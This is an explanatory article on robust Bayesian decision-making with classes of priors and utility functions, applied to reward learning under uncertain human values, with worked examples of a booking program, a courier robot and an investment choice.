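# Robust Bayes decisions when human values are uncertain: choosing across a class of reward functions

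## Acting on values that are only partly known

Robust Bayes is a method for making decisions when the evidence does not determine exactly how probable each state of the world is or how good each outcome is. An ordinary Bayesian analyst uses one probability distribution and one measure of value, and recommends the option that does best on average. A robust Bayesian analyst uses a class of each, repeats the calculation for every pairing, and looks for recommendations that hold throughout. Statisticians developed the method largely to check how far a conclusion depended on a debatable prior, the probability distribution from which an analysis starts, but it applies equally to debatable values. This use matters in artificial intelligence because developers train systems on human judgements that rarely settle exactly what people want.

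### Utility, reward and return

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how such numbers can be derived. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so values of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff describe the same preferences, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius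 describe the same temperatures.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might produce, with each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For the lottery above, this gives 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944. They proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few conditions, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. One condition is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

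When decisions come in sequence, computer scientists use a reward function to score each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. When outcomes depend on chance, the expected return is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a booking program plans three months for the same traveller. The reward for each month is her utility for the city she is in, and each month counts for 0.9 times as much as the month before. One policy sends her to Bangkok for all three months. The other keeps her in Amsterdam for a month, until a fare to Cardiff becomes available, then sends her to Cardiff for two. If her utility is 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, the Bangkok policy returns 0.75 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 2.03.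 The Cardiff policy returns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71, so the program should book Bangkok.

Adding up months like this assumes that a month's value doesn't depend on what came before it, unless the state records that history. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that desires such as wanting to keep a promise are therefore hard to express with a reward function.

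### Learning rewards from people

Writing a reward function by hand is feasible for three cities but much harder for a task like "be a helpful assistant". Reward learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from people instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour. In preference-based methods, such as the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers use on chatbots, the person says which of two outcomes is better.

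People make mistakes, so the algorithm also needs a model of how their choices depend on their values. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time.

Now suppose the booking program knows that Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1 but has never run the lottery test, so it doesn't know the value of Bangkok. It asks the traveller one question, and she says she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. If she made no mistake, every value for Bangkok below 1 fits her answer. Here are two of them, with the return of each policy:

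| Value of a month in Bangkok | Bangkok policy | Cardiff policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 1.71 |

Both candidates fit the feedback perfectly, and they call for opposite bookings. The switch comes at a value of about 0.63.

Another question helps only if the remaining candidates imply different answers to it. Asking the traveller to compare Bangkok with Amsterdam adds nothing if the program already knows that she ranks Bangkok higher. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method for choosing comparisons that assigns such a pair an uncertainty of zero and looks for pairs that the remaining candidates rank differently. For the traveller, the two three-month plans would be a pair of this second kind.

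Demonstrations can also leave the reward uncertain. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an expert who keeps steering back to one state, from which chance leads either to that state again or to one of two others. The reward could be in any of the three. A learner who is still improving can reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero over time, and finds that in general watching them reveals only their preferred action in each state. In robotics, the reward function is commonly a weighted sum of features of the state. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is motivated by the problem that human teaching often leaves the weights on some features undetermined.

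More data does not always resolve this uncertainty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can remain in the feasible set, the set consistent with all the feedback, even when the feedback is unlimited. The paper calls this partial identifiability. It does no harm if every remaining reward function leads to the same decision. For example, if the traveller were choosing a single month in Cardiff or Bangkok, the program would not need to know what Bangkok was worth.

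### Picking one candidate, or averaging

The most common response is to pick one reward function that fits and treat it as the truth. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set of reward functions and optimise for it. Methods that represent uncertainty while they learn also end up treating one reward function as the truth. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that once the reward model is trained, the agent typically takes the model's predictions as ground truth.

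A Bayesian alternative keeps all the candidates and weights them by a posterior, the probability distribution obtained by updating the prior on the evidence. Suppose the program starts with equal weight on 0.5 and 0.9 for Bangkok, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 5. The traveller then has a 92% chance of answering "Cardiff" if Bangkok is worth 0.5, and a 62% chance if it is worth 0.9, because mistakes are more likely when the options are closer in value. After she answers "Cardiff", the weights become roughly 60% on 0.5 and 40% on 0.9.

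A program that acts on the best-fitting candidate, 0.5, books Cardiff. A program that averages over the candidates books Bangkok, because the Bangkok policy gets 0.6 × 1.36 + 0.4 × 2.44 = 1.79 and the Cardiff policy gets 1.71. Ramachandran and Amir favour averaging because posteriors in this field tend to have several peaks, and the highest peak can represent the rest poorly.

Averaging appears to carry the uncertainty through to the decision, but the appearance is misleading. For a given policy, let d(s, a) be its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. (The Bangkok policy has an occupancy of 2.71 in Bangkok and 0 elsewhere.) The expected return under a reward function R is then J(R) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), where the sum runs over all states and actions. Give each candidate Rᵢ the probability pᵢ, and write M for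 the mean reward function, M(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a). Then:

Σᵢ pᵢ J(Rᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

= Σ d(s, a) Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) M(s, a) = J(M)

A policy's expected return over the candidate reward functions equals its return under their mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for inverse reinforcement learning and welcomed it as a shortcut, since planning for one mean reward is much easier than planning for a distribution. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy that is best for the mean reward also minimises expected regret. This is because regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return available under the same candidate, and the choice of policy does not change that best return.

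The consequence is that a program which averages its candidates ranks policies exactly as a program with no doubts would, if that program were certain of M. In the example it behaves as if Bangkok were worth 0.66, a value that neither candidate gives. (The average also needs a common scale, which the fixed values for Amsterdam and Cardiff supply here.)

The proof assumes that the program will learn nothing more. It uses the same d(s, a) for every candidate, so the policy's behaviour cannot vary with which candidate is true. If the program can ask another question before booking, its behaviour does vary, and the second line no longer follows. A question that revealed the exact value of Bangkok would let the program book Cardiff in the 60% case and Bangkok in the 40% case, for an expected return of 2.00 instead of 1.79. Uncertainty about rewards therefore affects behaviour only while there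 is more to learn, after which a single utility function is enough to choose the policy.

### Keeping the candidates apart

A robust Bayesian would keep the candidates separate and compare the two policies under each. Suppose further questions had narrowed the value of Bangkok to between 0.7 and 0.95. The Bangkok policy would be better across that whole range, so the program could book it without deciding which value was correct. But 0.5 and 0.9 are both still possible, and neither policy is better under both. The analysis therefore returns both policies, because the evidence cannot rule out either, and choosing between them requires a further rule or a decision by the traveller.

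Robust Bayes is an obvious fit for reward learning because feedback by itself yields a set of candidate reward functions with no weights attached. The weights come from a prior that somebody chose, and neutral priors are hard to find. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) examines the most natural attempt, a uniform prior over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, and shows that it makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before any observations.

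A wide class, however, may rule out so little that it offers no guidance, and a rule that guards against the worst candidate may sacrifice a lot to protect against something far-fetched. Researchers have not settled how to trade these off. Lazzati and Metelli proposed a worst-case method and an averaging method in the same year. If the person's real values lie outside the class, a decision that every member of the class supports may still be wrong for that person.

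### Uncertainty about the world, about values, and about whether there is a value to find

The booking program may also face uncertainty about the world. Suppose the fare to Cardiff appears with probability q, and otherwise the traveller spends all three months in Amsterdam. The Cardiff policy is then worth 1.71 × q. Even if Bangkok were known to be worth 0.5, the program should book Bangkok if q were below about 0.79. Records of past fares would help it estimate q. If there are few records, a robust analysis uses a range of values for q, which is a simple case of a probability class.

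Fare records don't show how much she likes Bangkok. Only evidence about her can reduce that uncertainty, and the conclusions it supports depend on the assumed link between her values and her choices. If the model of her mistakes is wrong, more answers from her may only make the program more confident in the wrong number.

There may also be no such number. This is easy to miss in the holiday example, because a lottery seems able to pin down a value for Bangkok. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a person must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedoms. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good, which they call a preferential gap. They add that people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, so there may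 be no finished preference for an algorithm to discover beforehand.

Such gaps violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent the person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory. Philosophers disagree about how serious the violation is. Many deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill the gaps without violating the theory's other conditions. If she could fill them in several ways, each way corresponds to a different utility function.

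The same class of utility functions can therefore describe two different situations. If the class reflects ignorance of the person's values, one member is correct, a posterior gives the probability of each member being correct, and good questions narrow the class. But the person's values may have a real gap, in which case no member is correct and a 60% probability that Bangkok is "really" worth 0.5 is meaningless. A program that keeps asking will still get answers, and it may treat the answers as evidence of a preference the person already had, when the questions themselves produced it.

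## Combining a class of utility functions with a class of probabilities

The calculation is the same whether a class of utility functions reflects ignorance of a person's values or a real gap in them. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, the statistician James Berger defines the field as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". His list of inputs, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) quotes, includes the prior, the utility function and the model that connects the data to the state of the world. Any combination may be uncertain at once.

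Critics have always complained that the answers from Bayesian analysis depend on subjective inputs. In *Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Rios Insua and Ruggeri present the robust version as a reply, because it works out how much those inputs affect the answers. Berger wrote that a statistical answer is good only if every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data would give roughly the same one, a statement that motivated Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987).

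For a decision, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write down constraints that describe every utility function and every prior still in play.
2. Update each prior on the data by Bayes' rule, which gives a class of posteriors.
3. Compute the expected utility of each option under every pairing of a utility function with a posterior.
4. Compare the options two at a time, and discard any option that another one dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every pairing and better under some.
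5. Report what remains. If only one option remains, the answer is stable across the whole class. If several remain, the choice depends on something that nobody has yet settled.

### Stating the classes

Suppose a courier robot has to deliver a parcel across town. Exactly one of two roads is open, the north road with probability p and the south road with probability 1 − p. If the robot picks the closed road, the parcel doesn't arrive. The robot can also take a long detour that always works but makes the delivery late, or wait and then try the north road, which means a late delivery at best.

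The owner gives a punctual delivery a utility of 1 and no delivery a utility of 0. That fixes the scale, so all the uncertainty about values sits in one number, the utility v of a late delivery. The expected utilities are:

- north: p
- south: 1 − p
- detour: v
- delayed north: pv

The owner can't give an exact figure for v, but is sure it lies between 0.45 and 0.7. The evidence about the roads puts p between 0.3 and 0.6. Intervals like these are the simplest kind of class, and people can usually give one when they can't give an exact number.

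An interval is a special case of a set of linear constraints. With more roads, the owner might say only that the north road is at least as likely to be open as all the others together, which is an inequality between sums of probabilities. *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* is an early treatment of such inequalities and bounds, and uses them to rank strategies as far as possible. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes a general version in which each constraint sets a minimum for the expected value of some bet. The distributions that meet all the minimums form a convex set, so any mixture of two members is also a member. If there are finitely many states and constraints, a linear program (a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly) gives an option's lowest expected utility over the set.

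A third kind of class starts from a best guess and allows for its being wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, take all priors of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior that the analyst elicited, q is a "contamination", and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst thinks possible. If q can be any distribution at all, the worst case is easy to compute. It is (1 − ε) times the expected utility under π₀, plus ε times the utility in the worst state. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses the same identity for expected losses. With only two states, an ε-contamination class is just an interval described differently. A best guess of 3/7 for the north road with ε = 0.3 gives a lowest value of 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 and a highest value of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is the courier's range.

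If q can be any distribution, the class includes some strange priors, such as ones that put all the contamination on a single point. Berger and Berliner therefore also consider narrower classes, such as those in which q must be symmetric with a single peak.

Pericchi's survey, *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (1998), covers several more classes and repeats Berger's advice that the chosen class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. These aims conflict. Varying the parameters of a familiar family of distributions is simple, but the resulting class may be too narrow. Quantile classes, which put bounds on the probability of chosen regions, are natural to elicit but include very wild priors. A density-ratio class contains every prior whose curve, before rescaling,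 fits between a lower and an upper curve. Updating every member by Bayes' rule gives another density-ratio class, a convenient property that *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) relies on. But Pericchi warns that the two curves can be very hard to assess.

### Updating and comparing

The courier's range of 0.3 to 0.6 could itself be the result of an update. Suppose the robot started with priors for the north road between 0.22 and 0.5, and then a traffic camera indicated that the north road was open. If the camera is right 60% of the time whichever road is open, Bayes' rule turns a prior p into

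0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

With this formula, a prior of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and a prior of 0.22 becomes 0.3. The formula increases with p, so every prior between 0.22 and 0.5 gives a posterior between 0.3 and 0.6. The reading made the north road more likely under every prior, but the gap between the lowest and highest probabilities grew slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30.

The robot has to keep track of which posterior came from which prior. With a single prior, an agent that plans in advance for each possible reading makes the same choices as one that waits for the reading and then updates, a well-known result that *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) restates. With a class of priors, this holds for each prior separately, but a robot that uses its lowest prior after one camera reading and its highest after the other might follow a plan that is not optimal under any single prior.

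Here are the expected utilities at the four corners of the class, where p and v each take their lowest or highest value:

| p | v | North | South | Detour | Delayed north | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.135 | South |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | South and detour |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.27 | North |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | Detour |

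North beats delayed north in every row because delayed north is the same gamble with a worse prize. The detour also beats delayed north in every row. South does not dominate it, because in the last row south is worth 0.40 and delayed north 0.42. Each of the other three options is the single best choice in some row, so nothing dominates them. The robot can therefore discard only delayed north without learning more about the roads or the owner. To choose among the remaining three, it needs a further rule or more information.

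The class also shows which information would help. If the owner settled on v = 0.7, the detour would dominate the other options for every value of p. If the robot instead learned that p was exactly 0.4, south would be worth 0.6 and north 0.4, and the choice would depend only on whether v was above 0.6. In larger problems, analysts need a numerical measure of this kind of dependence. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops one for the posterior and another for the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of the data in each state. A decision maker can then accept lower expected performance to reduce sensitivity to either.

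Statisticians have studied priors more than utility functions, which may be reasonable for their usual work. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* finds that natural choices of utility function make little difference to robustness. But in that setting the utility function mainly determines how to summarise a posterior, such as which kind of average to report, whereas in the courier example changing v changes which road the robot should take.

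### Why the corners are enough for dominance

The class contains infinitely many pairings of p and v, but the table's four rows are enough to test for dominance because expected utility is bilinear. Each of its terms is a probability times a utility, so it is linear in the probabilities when the utilities are fixed, and linear in the utilities when the probabilities are fixed. The difference in expected utility between two options is also bilinear. For north and delayed north, the difference is p − pv.

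If we hold v fixed at any point in the courier's rectangle of values, the difference between two options is a linear function of p, so it is lowest at one end of p's interval. We can move p to that end without increasing the difference, then hold p fixed and do the same with v. This brings us to a corner where the difference is no larger than at the starting point. So if one option is at least as good as another at all four corners, it is at least as good everywhere. Moving instead to the ends where the difference is highest shows that if an option is strictly better anywhere, it is strictly better at some corner.

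When linear constraints define the classes, the extreme points of each class take the place of the corners. Troffaes (2012), in *Finite approximations to coherent choice*, proves that these points are sufficient for comparing options two at a time under a fixed utility function. He calculates that covering a probability class with a fine grid instead could require checking about 13,000 distributions for four states, and more than 10²⁷ for twenty, to keep the total error in the probabilities below 0.1. These are upper bounds, and many problems need far fewer.

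The corner test also assumes that any value of p can occur with any value of v. Suppose the owner minds late deliveries less on days when the north road is likely to be closed. Then some corners of the rectangle are combinations that can't occur, and the test may keep an option only because that option does well at one of those corners.

Checking only the corners can miss a potentially optimal option, meaning one that is best for at least one pairing. In the table, each of the three survivors is best in some row, so all three are potentially optimal. If the owner had instead put v between 0.45 and 0.55, south would be best in both rows with p = 0.3, and north would be best in both rows with p = 0.6. The detour would not be best in any row, but it would still be potentially optimal, because at p = 0.5 and v = 0.55 it is worth 0.55 and each road is worth only 0.5.

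Checking only the corners misses this because a potentially optimal option has to beat every other option at the same pairing, and the strongest alternative changes as p changes. The detour's lead over the better road is v − max(p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, in the middle of the range. In a coin-tossing example, Troffaes puts the probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.7 and compares six bets. The bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails is the single best one only when the probability is between 2/5 and 2/3, so checking just 0.28 and 0.7 would miss it.

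If only the probabilities are uncertain, we can find the potentially optimal options by solving one linear program for each option. If the utilities are uncertain too, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, so they are no longer linear and the search is harder.

### Six investments

A larger example comes from Insua (1990), in *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information*, which also derives the two classes from axioms that don't require people to be able to compare everything. A broker has to choose exactly one of six investments. Each pays out after a year, and the payoff depends on whether activity in the financial market is very low, low, medium or high. There are seven possible payoffs. The broker can't give exact probabilities or utilities, but accepts these limits:

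| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a very low market | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of a low market | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a medium market | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a high market | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Utility of the best payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of the second-best | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utility of the third-best | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Utility of the fourth-best | 0.75 | 0.85 |
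| Utility of the fifth-best | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Utility of the sixth-best | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Utility of the worst payoff | 0 | 0 |

In addition to the limits on each probability, the class reflects the broker's belief that a very low or low market is at least as likely as a medium or high one. The four probabilities add up to 1, so medium and high together can't exceed 0.5. A medium market has a probability of at least 0.1, so a high market can have at most 0.4, and the limit of 0.6 in the table has no effect. Some of the utility ranges overlap, so the limits alone would allow the third-best payoff to have a utility of 0.90 and the second-best only 0.85. Insua therefore also requires that a better payoff never have a lower utility.

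He then looks for investments that no other investment dominates and that are potentially optimal, meaning best under some probabilities and utilities in the class. He requires potential optimality because, if we knew the true probabilities and utilities, we would choose whichever investment was best under them.

The courier example shows that neither test makes the other redundant. If v is exactly 0.45, the detour beats north whenever p is below 0.45 and beats south whenever p is above 0.55, so neither road dominates it. But one road or the other is always worth at least 0.5, so the detour is never best. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains the difference for probabilities: an undominated option may need a different distribution to justify it against each rival, while a potentially optimal one needs a single distribution that justifies it against all of them. South is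 the opposite case if v is exactly 0.7. It ties with the detour for best at p = 0.3, so it is potentially optimal, but it is worse than the detour at every other value of p, so the detour dominates it.

The first, second, fourth and sixth investments pass both tests, so the broker can rule out the third and fifth without having named any exact probability. But the broker still has to choose among four options, even with fairly tight limits on eleven inputs and several constraints on how those inputs relate.

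### A class of reasonable priors, or a reasonable class

Pericchi's survey distinguishes two interpretations of a class of probabilities. In a sensitivity check, every prior in the class is one that a sensible person might hold given the available information, and the analyst varies the prior to see whether the answer changes. Alternatively, the class as a whole can represent ignorance. Pericchi then calls for "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors", so the individual members need not be plausible.

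The calculations are much the same, but the two interpretations lead to different classes. For a sensitivity check, the natural choice is a neighbourhood around a sensible prior, such as an ε-contamination class. Including every possible distribution to represent ignorance rarely works. If the courier's p could start anywhere between 0 and 1, it could still be anywhere in that range after the camera reading, or after a hundred more readings, because for any posterior value there is some prior that leads to it.

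The usual compromise is a near-ignorance class, which implies nothing about the main question beforehand but still allows learning from data. In Pericchi's example, we measure an unknown quantity with normally distributed error, and the class contains all priors of one shape and spread, centred anywhere. The class favours no location before the data arrive and gives useful bounds afterwards, although someone still has to choose the spread.

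The two kinds of class also behave differently when the data are surprising. Take an ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1, and suppose the best guess π₀ gave the observed data a probability of 1%, while some contamination q gave them 50%. Bayes' rule raises the weight on q, which represents doubt about π₀, from 0.1 to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.85, and the range of posterior answers widens. This widening is useful in a sensitivity check because it alerts the analyst to a conflict between the prior and the data. Pericchi notes that the conflict can't arise for near-ignorance classes that treat all locations alike, since they have no preferred guess for the data to contradict.

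The courier's interval for v can also be read either way. It could be a range around one exact value or, if the owner's values have a real gap, a complete description of those values.

### Doubts about the word "robust"

Methods that use sets of probabilities are often called "robust", but Cattaneo (2013) argues in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* that the label is unjustified. His main example is a bet. Six of the first seven trials of some process have succeeded, and we must bet on the eighth at odds of 4 to 1. Betting on success wins 1 or loses 4, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 0.8. Betting on failure wins 4 if the trial fails and loses 1 if it succeeds.

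Statisticians have proposed several neutral priors for this situation, and two of the best known lead to different bets. The uniform prior that Thomas Bayes used gives success a probability of 0.78, so we should bet on failure. Harold Jeffreys's prior gives 0.81, so we should bet on success. An analysis with only one prior is therefore not robust here.

The single prior can be replaced with a class of priors. The most popular class for this problem, the imprecise Dirichlet model, includes every prior in a standard family that has a given strength s. The strength works roughly like a number of imaginary earlier trials, and the share of successes among them, t, can be anything between 0 and 1. After the seven real trials, the probability of success is (st + 6) / (s + 7), which ranges from 0.75 to 0.875 if s = 1 and from 0.67 to 0.89 if s = 2. Both ranges include 0.8, so neither bet dominates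 the other.

But we still have to bet, so suppose we choose the side with the better worst-case expected result. With s = 1, that result is −0.25 for betting on success and −0.375 for betting on failure, so we bet on success. With s = 2, the figures are −0.67 and −0.44, so we bet on failure. Both values of s are in common use. The decision is as fragile as before, but it now depends on the choice of class instead of the choice of prior.

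Cattaneo's general argument is that we can think of choosing a prior as first choosing a class and then choosing a prior within it. Skipping the second step still leaves the arbitrary choice of a class, and an analysis that uses the class is robust only if slightly different classes would give the same answer. He suspects that people often say "more robust" when they only mean "less determinate".

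He also thinks that comparisons with ordinary Bayesian methods are often unfair, because they let only the method that uses a class answer "undecided". An ordinary Bayesian can have that option too. If staying undecided is worth 0.1 and t is one half, the Bayesian bets on success when s = 1/3, stays undecided when s = 1 and bets on failure when s = 2, rather than switching abruptly from one bet to the other.

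Even if the argument is right, a class can still be used as a sensitivity check. Cattaneo accepts that if only one option survives, it is the best option under every distribution in the class, which is what someone checking an ordinary Bayesian analysis wants to know. His objection applies when several options survive and someone still has to choose among them.

The courier's class is open to the same criticism. North remains an option only because p might be above 0.5. If the owner had put the top of the range at 0.49 instead of 0.6, south would have dominated north, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify one limit over the other. Troffaes points out that narrower classes leave fewer options, so apart from ties, widening a class can bring options back but can't remove any. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to make the range too wide, which leaves the robot with more options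 than it needs, than too narrow, which may rule out the best one.

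## The case for a set of utility functions instead of one

The courier robot's owner put the utility of a late delivery somewhere between 0.45 and 0.7. The theorems that derive a single utility function from axioms about preference assume completeness, which requires a person to be able to rank any two options. Without that axiom, much the same reasoning produces a set of utility functions. So an ordinary Bayesian who says that a rational owner has one number in mind, or ought to, is relying on completeness.

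### What remains without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses three axioms besides completeness. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity rules out preferences that flip suddenly when probabilities change by vanishingly small amounts. Together, the four axioms guarantee a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

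That theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann extended it to "horse lotteries", in which the state of the world determines which lottery a person gets. Sending the robot by the north road is a simple example, because what happens to the parcel depends on which road is open. Anscombe and Aumann added the axiom that a person ranks prizes the same way in every state, and derived exactly one probability distribution and one utility function.

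Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that people may not always be able to rank two alternatives. They expected a theory without completeness to involve "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they thought less satisfactory and did not develop. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, took up the suggestion, which a 2002 draft of their paper quotes. They kept the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, and proved that there is a set U of utility functions such that

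A is at least as good as B if and only if E_A(u) ≥ E_B(u) for every u in U

where E_A(u) is the expected utility of lottery A under u. The theorem holds for any finite set of prizes and for many infinite ones.

Suppose the courier's owner must choose between a late delivery for certain and a lottery that gives a punctual delivery with probability x and no delivery otherwise. The owner prefers the late delivery if x is below 0.45 and the lottery if x is above 0.7. Between those values, the owner can't rank the two options, which is different from being indifferent, or finding them equally good. For example, the owner can't rank the late delivery against the lottery with x = 0.5 or the one with x = 0.55, but prefers the second lottery to the first. If the owner were indifferent between the late delivery and each lottery, the two lotteries would also have to be equally good, which contradicts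 that preference.

In 1962, Aumann had instead looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have. For the owner, a function that gives a late delivery a utility of 0.6 would do this. But it also ranks the late delivery above the lottery with x = 0.5, which the owner never did. The set U keeps the original range of utilities, which nobody could recover from 0.6 alone.

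Different sets can represent the same preferences. If the functions with v = 0.45 and v = 0.7 both rank one lottery above another, then so does every function in between, so the two endpoints represent the owner's preferences as well as the whole interval does. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become the same set once we add to each every weighted average, change of zero, change of unit and limit.

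### Preferred directions

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from the theory of horse lotteries, so that beliefs and values can both be imprecise. He begins with five axioms, for a finite number of states and consequences:

- Preference is transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.
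- If one sequence of options is always at least as good as another, the same is true of their limits.
- One consequence is at least as good as all the others, and one is at least as bad.
- The best consequence is strictly better than the worst.

We can write an option X as a table whose entry X(s, c) is the chance of consequence c in state s. Subtracting another option Y from X shows which chances rise and which fall when a person switches from Y to X. Nau proves that the preference between X and Y depends only on this difference.

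Suppose X′ − Y′ equals X − Y. Then X + Y′ equals Y + X′, so a 50-50 mixture of X and Y′ is the same option as a 50-50 mixture of Y and X′. If X is at least as good as Y, mixing each equally with X′ preserves the ranking, so the mixture of X and X′ is at least as good as the mixture of Y and X′, which is also the mixture of X and Y′. Both mixtures now share X, and removing it shows that X′ is at least as good as Y′. The same argument works with other proportions when one difference is a multiple of the other.

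A person's preferences can therefore be described by a set of preferred directions, the changes they regard as no worse than no change. Any positive multiple of a preferred direction is also preferred. By independence and transitivity, the sum of two preferred directions is preferred too. A set with these two properties is a convex cone, and continuity implies that the cone contains its boundary.

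A standard result in geometry says that a flat surface through the origin can separate a closed convex cone from any direction outside it. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function w that assigns a number to every consequence in every state, and an option X scores Σ X(s, c) w(s, c). X is at least as good as Y if and only if X scores at least as high as Y under every such w.

Nau calls each w a state-dependent expected utility. w(s, c) is the probability of state s times the value of c in that state. In the courier example, w(north open, late) is p × v. If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space, and only one w remains.

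### Four kinds of imprecision

The next step is to split each w into a probability and a utility. Nau distinguishes four cases. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) axiomatised the most general one. Several researchers, including Cedric Smith in 1961, developed the case of imprecise beliefs.

| What is imprecise | What represents the preferences | Developed by |
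|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A set of probability distributions with one utility function | Smith and others |
| Values | A set of utility functions with one probability distribution | Aumann; Dubra and colleagues |
| Both, assessed separately | A set of each, in every combination | Insua |
| Both, possibly linked | A set of particular probability-utility pairs | Seidenfeld and colleagues |

The courier's class has two independent sets, one of probabilities and one of utilities. Nau thinks this form lacks a compelling basis in axioms, although it arises naturally when an analyst asks about beliefs and values separately. Insua, for example, derives the probabilities from one group of axioms and the utilities from another, but he only assumes that one alternative is at least as good as another when it is at least as good under every combination of probability and utility.

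Representing preferences by a set of probability-utility pairs requires a stronger axiom than the one Anscombe and Aumann used. Their axiom, adapted to incomplete preferences, applies to prizes that are the same in every state. If a person prefers one such prize to another supposing that a particular state occurs, and gives that state at least some minimum probability, they must have the same preference supposing any other state. Nau shows that this guarantees at least one probability-utility pair in the representing set, but the set may also contain functions that don't correspond to any pair. In his example, a gamble pays the worst prize, a middling prize or the best prize, depending on which of three states occurs. Given a few stated preferences, the standard axioms imply only that the gamble is worth at least 0.5, but it is worth at least 0.564 under every pair that fits those preferences.

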